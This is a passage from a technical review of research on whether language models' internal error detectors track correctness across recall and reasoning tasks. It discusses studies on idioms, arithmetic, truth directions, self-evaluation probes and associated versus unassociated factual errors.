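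Their evidence for composition comes from each model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how far someone could infer an idiom's meaning from its words. The models gave higher ratings to the idioms they interpreted correctly. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, gave an average of 2.40 to English idioms it got right and 1.68 to those it got wrong. But the ratings could partly reflect memory, because a model may give an idiom a higher rating if it has memorized the meaning, just as people who already know "kick the bucket" may find its meaning more obvious from the words.

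The evidence that models use context is more direct. Adding example sentences improved accuracy, most of all in Korean and Turkish, where the models had memorized relatively few idioms. QwQ-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to reason at length, did better in all six languages when it reasoned before answering.

A model that can't complete an idiom may still have memorized its meaning rather than composing it. For example, it may have read a definition of a Turkish idiom and stored the meaning but not the exact wording. The completion test is therefore better at identifying idioms a model has memorized than at identifying those it hasn't.

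### Frequent phrases

Models may also store phrases that are entirely compositional. In *Are Frequent Phrases Directly Retrieved like Idioms?*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2023) compared idioms such as "spill the beans" with frequent literal phrases ("spill the milk") and rare ones ("spill the rice"). Ninety English speakers read the last word about equally fast in idioms and frequent phrases, and more slowly in rare ones.

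GPT-2 Small showed the same pattern in surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is in its context. Median surprisal was 5.4 for idioms, 6.4 for frequent phrases and 12.7 for rare ones, and the difference between idioms and frequent phrases was not statistically significant. Only one of the other seven models tested, a small recurrent network, also matched the human pattern, so the result does not hold for language models in general. In the three larger versions of GPT-2, surprisal was lower for idioms than for frequent phrases, even though Rambelli and colleagues had matched the two for frequency.

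We can't tell from low surprisal whether a model stored "spill the milk" or is just good at predicting *milk*. If the model did store it, the phrase is like the question about the capital of García Márquez's home country, which looks compositional but may need only recall.

### A direction that separates reasoning from memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the distinction across whole tasks. They took the difference of means between questions that call for reasoning and those that call for memory, which gives a direction $r$ pointing toward reasoning.

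GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, required on a scale from 0 to 1, and the questions were sorted into reasoning and memory groups by these ratings. Math word problems were added to the reasoning group, and trivia and Chinese humanities questions to the memory group. In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2), the activations for the two groups were mostly separated, especially in the middle layers.

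The separation was gradual. Exam questions that GPT-4o rated higher for reasoning tended to have activations further along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama-3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which require both memory and reasoning, lay near the boundary.

To test whether the direction affects what a model does, Hong and colleagues moved activations along it while the model answered:

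$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward reasoning and a negative one toward memory. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ on separate questions, then pushed each model in the direction that suited the task. Gemma 2 improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on the exam questions that require reasoning. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose by 7.8 percentage points on the two groups of exam questions but only 2.0 points on the other four question sets, and in two cases it didn't rise at all. The direction clearly affects performance, but the gains outside the exam are too small to show that it controls reasoning in general.

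Hong and colleagues also identified 184 exam questions that Llama-3-8B answered incorrectly and for which its activations lay on the opposite side from the one GPT-4o's rating implied. In one example, the model had to give the speed of a sound wave after its frequency was multiplied by four. The speed doesn't change, but the model used reasoning and answered that it fell to a quarter of its original value. When they shifted the model's activations toward the memory side, it answered correctly. Moving the activations to the expected side corrected 21% of the 184 errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the original answers were wrong, so any change to the activations could only raise the score.

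Another experiment used GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in 100 of them. When Hong and colleagues pushed models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the changed problems than on the originals. They suspect the models had seen the originals in training and partly remembered them. If so, a word problem can test recall in one model and compositional reasoning in another.

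The reasoning and memory questions also differ in subject and wording, so the direction may partly separate math from trivia. The direction works across several languages and question formats, which makes a purely superficial explanation less likely. But it separates types of questions rather than right and wrong answers. If a model makes more mistakes in math than in trivia, a probe trained on a mixture of the two could get a good AUROC just by detecting the type of question.

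### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found that language models solve short arithmetic problems in a way that partly resembles lookup, although arithmetic looks like a clear case of computation because no model can have memorized every possible answer. The paper mainly studied how Llama-3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and reported similar results for Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

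Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on one arithmetic problem while replacing a single component's output with its output on a different problem, then measured how much the answer changed. They found that a few *attention heads*, components that carry information between tokens, copy the numbers and the operator to the last token. Feed-forward sublayers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When they kept only the important components and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages, the model retained 96% of its performance.

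Within those later sublayers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. One, for example, is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem falls within a certain range. Many small effects like these combine to produce 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, so no single neuron has to identify it. Of the most important neurons, 91% fitted at least one such rule, or *heuristic*. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off a few of the heuristics relevant to a problem, accuracy dropped sharply.

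They describe this method as neither a robust algorithm nor memorization, although they also call the neurons "memorized heuristics". Both descriptions are reasonable. The model doesn't need to have stored "226 − 68 = 158", and it has to combine many contributions to reach the answer, but each contribution is a stored link between a pattern in the problem and a set of likely answers.

Other research on arithmetic supports this. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found that models learn multiplication as a collection of shortcuts, starting with those that involve the fewest tokens, rather than as a general procedure. Baeumel (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models adding numbers look only one digit ahead to see whether they need to carry. That is enough for 47 + 38, where 7 + 8 is more than 9 and so produces a carry. But in 445 + 155, the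 tens add up to 9, so whether to carry into the hundreds depends on the units, which are two digits ahead. The shortcut is particularly unreliable when a model adds more than two numbers.

If an error detector trained on trivia also works on short sums, it may have transferred from one kind of lookup to another. Success on problems where the model has to produce and use intermediate results would be better evidence that the detector works on compositional reasoning.

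### Idioms with two possible readings

Trivia and arithmetic differ in how a model reaches the answer, but also in subject, wording and length. An idiom that also makes literal sense removes most of the other differences, because a model can either retrieve or compose the meaning of the same words. If a man kicks the bucket after a long illness, the model can retrieve the meaning "died". If he kicks the bucket across the yard, it has to combine the ordinary meanings of *kick* and *bucket*.

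In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 245 idioms that can be read figuratively or literally. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B and ran checks on three other models of up to 8 billion parameters. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where *old* or *sick* would fit the figurative meaning and *angry* or *mad* the literal one. For each idiom, they compared the total probability the model assigned to 20 words typical of each reading.

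They then replaced the output of parts of the model at the idiom's tokens with an average over all the idiom sentences. Doing this to the attention heads in the second layer lowered the probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16. From the fifth layer on, replacements made almost no difference. Replacements in the early layers had much less effect on plain paraphrases, such as "He would die because he was so", so these layers seem to do something specific to idioms.

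Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, reached a similar conclusion about Gemma 2-2B with a different method. Within the first few layers, the activation for "That was a piece of cake" became noticeably more similar to the one for "That was easy" than the activation for "That was a slice of cake" did. Some attention heads were active for many idioms, but they used a different direction to match up the words of each one, so Gomes found no general "idiom direction" in these heads. This is compatible with the findings of Hong and colleagues, who looked at the activations between layers rather than inside attention heads, but it is a reason not to assume that all retrieval looks the same internally.

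Retrieving the figurative meaning doesn't erase the literal one. Oh and colleagues found that the figurative meaning reaches the final prediction mainly through the token after the idiom ("because"), while a more direct route from the idiom's own tokens favors the literal meaning. In a literal context, where the previous sentence described a vending machine that ate someone's coins, the model still retrieved the figurative meaning, but less strongly. Disabling an early feed-forward sublayer lowered the probability of the figurative words by up to 0.33, compared with 0.62 in figurative contexts. As in people, retrieval and composition seem to happen together, so a matched pair of sentences changes how much the model relies on each without fully separating them.

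None of these idiom studies trains an error detector on figurative uses and tests it on literal ones. Haviv and colleagues come closest with their classifiers, but they chose idioms that can be completed only from memory. Oh and colleagues used more suitable idioms, but their unfinished sentences don't suit this test because neither *old* nor *angry* is a wrong completion without context. A researcher would have to add context that shows whether the idiom is figurative or literal, ask the model what happened, and mark its answers.

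The added context would reintroduce some surface cues. In *IdiomX*, Sharara and Abi Akl (2026) provide over 190,000 examples of idioms labeled as figurative or literal, many written by GPT-4-class models. A classifier that uses only which words occur in a sentence, not their order, distinguished the two uses with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for the best language model they trained. Any test of error detectors on such sentences would need a baseline like this classifier.

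Errors on literal uses of idioms may also be atypical of compositional errors. Sharara and Abi Akl's best classifier labeled "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" as figurative. A language model that made the same mistake would have retrieved the idiom's meaning when it needed to compose the literal one. A detector that caught this error might still miss an error made during composition, such as a wrong intermediate result in a longer problem.

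## The case for one signal that serves recall and reasoning

A probe trained on trivia should work on reasoning if a model represents the correctness of all its answers in the same way. There is some reason to expect this, because responses such as hedging or self-correction suit both a misremembered date and an arithmetic error. If each kind of mistake had its own signal, later layers would need a separate way to read each one, so a shared signal would be simpler.

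On this view, probes fail on new tasks because their training data was too narrow. If the questions that a model gets right in training are mostly about famous people, a probe can score well by detecting fame. With more varied questions, cues like fame would become less reliable, until only the shared signal predicted correctness on all of them. If so, a probe trained on enough varied facts should also work on problems that require reasoning, even if its training data contained none.

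### From trivia to math and code

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early test of this prediction on Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled thirty answers from the model and recorded the share that were right. They then trained the model to predict this share from the question alone. They call the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

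They tested the trivia-trained predictor on arithmetic, on writing Python functions, on the math word problems of GSM8K and on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. They also trained a second predictor on all of these tasks except the word problems. The AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model were:

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA |
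|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Every score is above 0.5, so the predictor learned something from trivia that is useful elsewhere. Transfer improved with model size, but it was weak except on arithmetic, where large numbers may make the hard problems easy to spot. The lowest score was on LAMBADA, which requires no calculation, so the results don't divide neatly into recall and reasoning.

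The wider training included no word problems but still raised the score on them to 0.752, as the one-signal view predicts. However, it did include arithmetic, which word problems also require, so the improvement could come from that similarity rather than from the variety of the training data.

The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, the model answers correctly 70% of the time when the prediction is 70%. The trivia-trained predictor was well calibrated on trivia but mostly underconfident elsewhere. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The trivia-trained predictor scored 0.431 on LAMBADA, where it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. On arithmetic it scored 0.194,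 against 0.042 after the wider training, even though its ranking there was excellent. The wider training made the predictor overconfident on word problems instead of underconfident.

Some of the best evidence for a general signal comes from experiments that changed the text shown to the model with a question. The 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%. P(IK) on word problems also generally rose as Kadavath and colleagues showed the model more of a worked solution. Correct solutions raised it more than incorrect ones, and solutions to unrelated problems lowered it. Because the question stayed the same each time, the predictor can't have been responding only to the question's subject.

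But in these experiments, Kadavath and colleagues retrained the entire model along with the predictor, rather than training a probe on a fixed model, so the training may have created a signal that wasn't there before. The results show that a model can learn to predict its success on several tasks, but not that it already represents correctness in the same way across those tasks.

### A truth direction and the word "not"

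Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a single truth direction in unmodified Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. The two kinds of statement share almost no wording, so surface cues are unlikely to explain this result.

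A probe might still be detecting probable text rather than true text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained another probe to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that made no factual claim. That probe did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones when the probable endings were false. For example, *France* is a probable but false ending to "The city of Paris is not in".

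They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They showed Llama-2-13B statements about Spanish words, asked it to label them true or false, and shifted the activations of false statements along a difference-of-means direction trained on both plain and negated statements about cities. Let $D$ be the average probability of the label "true" minus that of "false". The effect of the shift is

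$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. Shifting from false to true had an effect of 0.85, and the reverse shift had an effect of 0.97. But the direction from the probable-text probe also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, possibly because true statements about Spanish words tend to be probable. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but weaker evidence that they represent only truth.

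Marks and Tegmark cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who found that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not". In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separated along one line and their negations along another, roughly at right angles to the first. They suggest that this happens when the activations represent both truth and a second feature, such as how closely the things in the statement are associated.

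Suppose an activation had just two numbers, the first for truth and the second for association:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two statements finds the direction (2, 2), which gives both negated statements a score of 0, so it can't separate them. If the association numbers were twice as large, the probe would rank the negated statements backwards. Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in some early layers. Training on all four statements gives the direction (2, 0), so the scores depend only on truth. In practice, adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly to other negated statements.

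This repair needs two dimensions, one for truth and one for the feature that reverses under negation. Bhandari and colleagues list *Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) among several papers that found truth represented in more than one dimension. A shared truth direction can exist in such a space, but a probe trained only on ordinary statements may miss it. Researchers have extended this idea by training jointly on many kinds of truth.

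Larger models may need less of this repair. In Llama-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in Llama-2-70B it was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models develop more general concepts as they grow, in which case failures in small models are weaker evidence against a shared signal. However, all of their statements were simple and uncontroversial, and they excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth, so their results don't show that a model represents the correctness of its own answers in the same way.

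### Evaluating an answer after giving it

A model that checks its answers separately from producing them could use the same check for recalled and computed answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from decision neuroscience to look for such a check.

On a *first-order* account, one signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In a language model, this signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. Even when the chosen answer has a low probability, it still ranks above the alternatives, so the signal can't show that a different answer is better. On a *second-order* account, the model also evaluates the answer after producing it, and this evaluation can conflict with the choice. Kumaran and colleagues compare producing and evaluating an answer to recall and recognition. Someone may be unable to remember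 a name but still recognize that the name they came up with is wrong.

Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence, without writing out any reasoning. It was then shown each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and allowed to answer again. Probes read the activation at the line break right after the answer, before the request to check it, and predicted whether Gemma would accept the answer.

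Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, the probe separated those Gemma would accept from those it would reject with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for a predictor that combined stated confidence with token probabilities. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.917 and 0.646.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses this information by replacing the answer's tokens with averages. This almost eliminated the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break in a single layer recovered about three quarters of that ability.

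These results are strong evidence for the second-order account, at least for trivia. But the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is correct. A detector that matched Gemma's verdicts perfectly would miss 68% of Gemma's errors. Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness no better than its token probabilities did (0.74 versus 0.76).

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They analyzed only the "neither" category because Gemma almost always accepted its answers in the other two. MNLI is more compositional than trivia because the model has to work out what both sentences mean, but it doesn't require a chain of intermediate results. The probe trained on trivia verdicts scored 0.587 on MNLI, which is close to chance, while the probe trained on MNLI scored 0.934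 on trivia.

This asymmetry is compatible with a shared signal. A probe trained on MNLI may find that signal, while a probe trained on trivia may rely on other features that predict the verdict equally well on trivia. In that case, training on trivia would still be a poor way to build a monitor for reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the second answer would be correct, which is closer to error detection. Those probes transferred poorly in both directions (0.560 from trivia to MNLI and 0.549 in reverse).

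They also compared the verdict direction with one that predicted how reliably Gemma could answer each question, much like P(IK). The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.007. They concluded that the two signals are independent, which suggests that a model may need at least one signal before it answers and another afterward. But low similarity is weak evidence that two probes detect different things, because the trivia and MNLI verdict probes had a similarity of only 0.132 even though one of them transferred very well to the other's task.

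Kumaran and colleagues chose tasks without written reasoning so that the model couldn't correct itself just by rereading its steps. They suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test this.

### Better labels for factual questions

The probes of Bhandari and colleagues, which judged whether an added "True" or "False" was correct, beat conventional probes in five of six tests on new question sets. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the label is

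$$z = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the added word is "True"} \\ 1-c & \text{if the added word is "False"} \end{cases}$$

Neither the answer nor the word predicts this label by itself, so the probe has to combine them. Bhandari and colleagues therefore used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.11 in five cases. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure subjects.

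Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models have a transferable signal of correctness. But the balanced labels don't exclude every shortcut. If short answers are usually right, a network could learn to rate "True" as correct after short answers and "False" as correct after long ones. They acknowledge that their network might be combining cues in this way.

The signal also doesn't seem confined to a few dimensions. With only the 64 main directions of variation in Gemma-2-2b's activations, the probe retained 95% of its margin over chance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA.

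All three of their datasets consist of factual questions, and their stated goal is to detect errors in factual recall. Their results are evidence for a signal shared across collections of facts, but a model could have that signal without having a comparable one for reasoning.

### Falsehoods that a model would write

Even for factual statements alone, the evidence depends on how researchers choose the false ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made many of their false statements by random substitution, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced those results with Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, then tried more realistic false statements.

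They first replaced the random errors with false statements that the model considered about as probable as the true ones, or more so. Llama's best average accuracy fell from 83% to 74%, or to 77% when they also trained the probe on the new statements. They then used the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions, and the best average accuracy was only 59% for Llama and 58% for OPT, compared with about 50% for guessing.

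In this last test, Servedio and colleagues both trained and tested the probes on model-written answers, so the low accuracy is not just a failure to transfer from artificial statements. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so a probe couldn't rely on recognizing easy questions, as a predictor that sees only the question does.

A defender of the one-signal view could reply that these models were small and old and that the probes read only the last token. Orgad and colleagues got much better results from the token that contained the answer. Bhandari and colleagues also reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 on TriviaQA with even smaller models, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These results suggest that Servedio and colleagues underestimated the signal, but they also show that its apparent strength depends heavily on the test, even without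 a reasoning step.

### The missing result

To establish the one-signal view, researchers would have to train a probe on recall alone, leave the model unchanged, and show that the probe detects errors in multi-step problems, not just one-step sums, nearly as well as a probe trained on those problems. None of these experiments does that. Kadavath and colleagues come closest, but they retrained the model and still reached only 0.624 on word problems after training on trivia. The probe would also have to beat a surface baseline, because long problems are often visibly harder than short ones.

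Supporters would also need to say in advance how varied the training facts must be. Otherwise, they could blame every failure on narrow training data, and no result could count against a shared signal.

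## The case that detectors read recall, not correctness

A probe can do well on trivia without detecting correctness. If a model has learned a lot about the subject of a question, it can retrieve an answer, and if it has learned little, it has to guess. A probe that only separated retrieval from guessing would catch most of the guesses, which are usually wrong, but it would miss cases where the model retrieves something that doesn't answer the question. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that detectors mostly work this way, because activations show whether the model is drawing on a stored association, not whether its answer is true.

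If detectors pick up whether a model recalled a fact rather than whether its answer is correct, they could do well on recall tasks without any shared signal of correctness. They would probably miss errors on compositional tasks when a model retrieves every fact it needs but combines them wrongly.

### Guesses and false associations

A model trained on almost no text about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Its training data contains far more about Barack Obama, and much of that mentions Chicago, so the model may give his birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues point out that the same association also produces right answers. Their example is that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually taught there, but the argument holds with "taught" as well. Because the model uses the same association for the right and wrong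 answers, its activations may look much the same for both.

They call errors like "Chicago" *associated* and errors like "Portland" *unassociated*. To study them, they wrote 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of … is". LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 correctly. The researchers then ran the prompts again while blocking attention from the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it. They measured how much this changed the model's output with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $P$ contains the output probabilities before the change and $Q$ those after it,

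$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It is large if blocking Obama's name turns a confident "Chicago" into a spread over dozens of cities, and small if the model would have output "Portland" for almost anyone. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence among right answers as the cutoff. Of LLaMA's 8,787 errors, they classified the 1,406 above the cutoff as associated and the other 7,381 as unassociated.

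For each kind of error, they trained detectors on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
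| Views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with the last-token probe scoring 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed also worked less well on associated errors, scoring 0.62 on LLaMA compared with 0.84 on unassociated ones.

Page views, one of the two surface baselines in the last two rows, detect unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe, so activations add only 0.06 there. On associated errors, where both baselines are at chance, activations add about 0.20. That is too little for a reliable detector, but it suggests that activations contain something besides the model's familiarity with the person. This may not be correctness, because if LLaMA gets birth dates wrong more often than spouses, for example, a probe could gain a little just by telling the two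 kinds of question apart.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong, while keeping its right answers unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new ones. It refused associated errors and questions it had answered correctly at nearly the same rate, 28% and 29.5%. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new associated errors. This is useful evidence because the training could adjust the model itself, whereas a probe might fail for lack of flexibility. However, the training was only a single pass through 2,000 examples.

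### What the cutoff builds in

The split between associated and unassociated errors depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff, and they tested only one. Suppose that divergence was spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both right and wrong answers, so that it had no relation to correctness. The cutoff would then be the average, 0.5. A detector that treated a larger divergence as a sign of a right answer would do no better than chance overall, with an AUROC of 0.5. But sorting the errors by divergence would alone make it score 0.75 on unassociated errors, which all fall below the average, and 0.25 on associated errors, which all fall above it.

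About 84% of LLaMA's real errors, however, fell below the cutoff, so right answers probably depend more on the subject than errors do. A trained probe can also use features other than the divergence. If the activations before an answer contained a strong, separate signal of correctness, the probe trained on associated errors should have detected it wherever the cutoff was set. That probe reached only 0.69, and some of that may come from the cutoff itself, since a probe could learn that unusually heavy reliance on the name marks associated errors. The cutoff therefore probably exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of error, but it doesn't explain why the probe detected so little other signal.

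Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting makes the attention results unsurprising. As a separate check, they corrupted the activations at the person's name, which disrupted right answers and associated errors to a similar extent. But information from the name can reach the end of the prompt only through attention, which they had already used to sort the errors, so this check is less independent than it seems.

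Popularity is better evidence because the sorting did not use it. Among the people with the fewest page views, 1% of prompts led to associated errors and 94% to unassociated ones. Among those with the most, the figures were 14% and 34%. We would expect this pattern if associated errors come from knowing a lot about someone. It also makes it less likely that they come from guessing a father's surname from his child's. Such a guess would depend on the name even if the model had stored nothing about the person, but these guesses should be at least as common for obscure people as for famous ones.

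Another limitation is that the two studies took their measurements at different points. Cheang and colleagues used activations at the end of the prompt to analyze how the model arrives at an answer, while Kumaran and colleagues found their second-order signal just after Gemma had written its answer. A model might show no sign of error before answering "Chicago" and still reject that answer after writing it. However, Gemma accepted most of its wrong answers, and nobody has checked whether those were mostly associated errors.

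### Truth signals and familiar wording

If probes respond to stored associations, they should do worse when a statement no longer looks like text the model has read. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have").

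They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the average surprisal of its $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{surprisal}(u_i)\right)$$

For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity closely tracked how often the statement's word sequences appeared in that text.

The researchers trained a new probe on each altered version, so a lower AUROC means that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not that an old probe had failed to transfer. On simple factual statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher, and their scores fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order raised the perplexity. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so it doesn't only affect facts the model never knew. Among the models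 compared, the decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, which fits poorly with Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that models develop more general concepts of truth as they get larger.

Familiarity doesn't explain everything. Translation lowered AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the score of a nonlinear probe, which fits the idea that negated statements need a differently trained probe but are no harder to classify. Subjects that were more familiar to begin with were not always more robust, as scores fell sharply for US history but fell little for electrical engineering.

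These results are also consistent with the probes detecting truth. A typo in a name may prevent a model from working out who the statement is about, in which case a good truth signal should weaken too. When Haller and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether the altered statements were true, its judgments deteriorated even faster than the probes did. The experiment shows that the signal depends on familiar wording, but it could be either a recall signal or a correctness signal in a model that is easily confused.

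TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is a more direct test because the familiar answers are false. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that DRIFT, a detector that learns from how activations change between layers, reached an AUROC of 0.729 on it, while output probabilities reached only 0.54. A detector that measured only the strength of an association should have done badly here. But five other activation detectors were close to chance on every dataset in the comparison, so the signal DRIFT uses is not easy to find.

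### When the model knows every part

To tell whether Mozart or Schubert died younger, a model needs four dates and two subtractions. It could recall all four dates correctly, get one subtraction wrong, and name Mozart, who died at 35, instead of Schubert, who died at 31. A detector that read recall would find four strong associations and miss the error. It might also flag correct answers that the model worked out, since these don't come from one stored association. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor, which was trained on trivia, was mostly underconfident outside trivia. This fits the prediction, although an unfamiliar question format could have the same effect.

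Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, measured how often models answer questions wrongly despite knowing the relevant facts. Their test, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions, each about two scientists with very similar careers. A short description fits both until a final detail rules one out. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked two yes-or-no questions per item, here whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did.

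Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 424 of those cases (60.66%), it answered both fact questions correctly. Across eight settings of models from four companies, this share ranged from 36% to 80%.

A high share partly reflects how much a model knows. Claude answered both fact questions correctly for 76% of all items, so even errors unrelated to knowledge would mostly have fallen on those items. Knowing the facts did help, since Claude chose the wrong scientist on 19% of the items where it got both right and 40% of the others. A model that guessed on both yes-or-no questions would get both right a quarter of the time, so some of the 424 errors may involve facts that Claude didn't know.

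The counts also make it possible to work out how well a detector could do if it responded only to whether Claude knew the facts. Suppose it flagged every item on which Claude got at least one fact question wrong. It would flag 39.3% of the errors and 18.7% of the right answers. For a detector that gives only two scores, this means

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.393 - 0.187) \approx 0.60$$

So even a detector that perfectly read Claude's answers to the fact questions would do little better than chance. At a high thinking setting, Claude made only 182 errors, 66 of them on items where it knew both facts, and the same calculation gives about 0.77. Longer reasoning removed most of the errors on items where Claude knew both facts, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from not knowing a fact. A detector that measured the strength of recall in finer steps might do better in both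 cases.

Scientist QA is imperfect evidence that recall succeeded and composition failed. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, Claude's errors fell from 699 to 5, so comparing the two people was evidently easy once the facts were supplied. Claude may recall Einstein's prize when asked about it directly but not while reading a description of someone else. If so, recall failed when the task required it, and a detector of weak recall might flag the error.

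Claude's activations are not public, so the researchers tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three activation detectors scored between 0.569 and 0.657 on the full set. All three scored slightly higher on the items where the model knew both facts, between 0.573 and 0.730. If they detected only whether the model knew the facts, they should have scored lower on these items, because the model knew both facts whether its answer was right or wrong. The differences don't support the recall view, but they are too small to refute it.

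Another set of 500 questions in the same paper puts the decisive information in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall a biographical fact. The questions resemble one that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because they associate short distances with walking, even though the car has to be there. Claude got 16.2% of the 500 wrong, and GPT-5.2 got 8.8%. These errors are closer to pure failures of composition and would be a good test for activation detectors, but Hu and colleagues didn't run one on them.

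### Known facts that go wrong in a chain of reasoning

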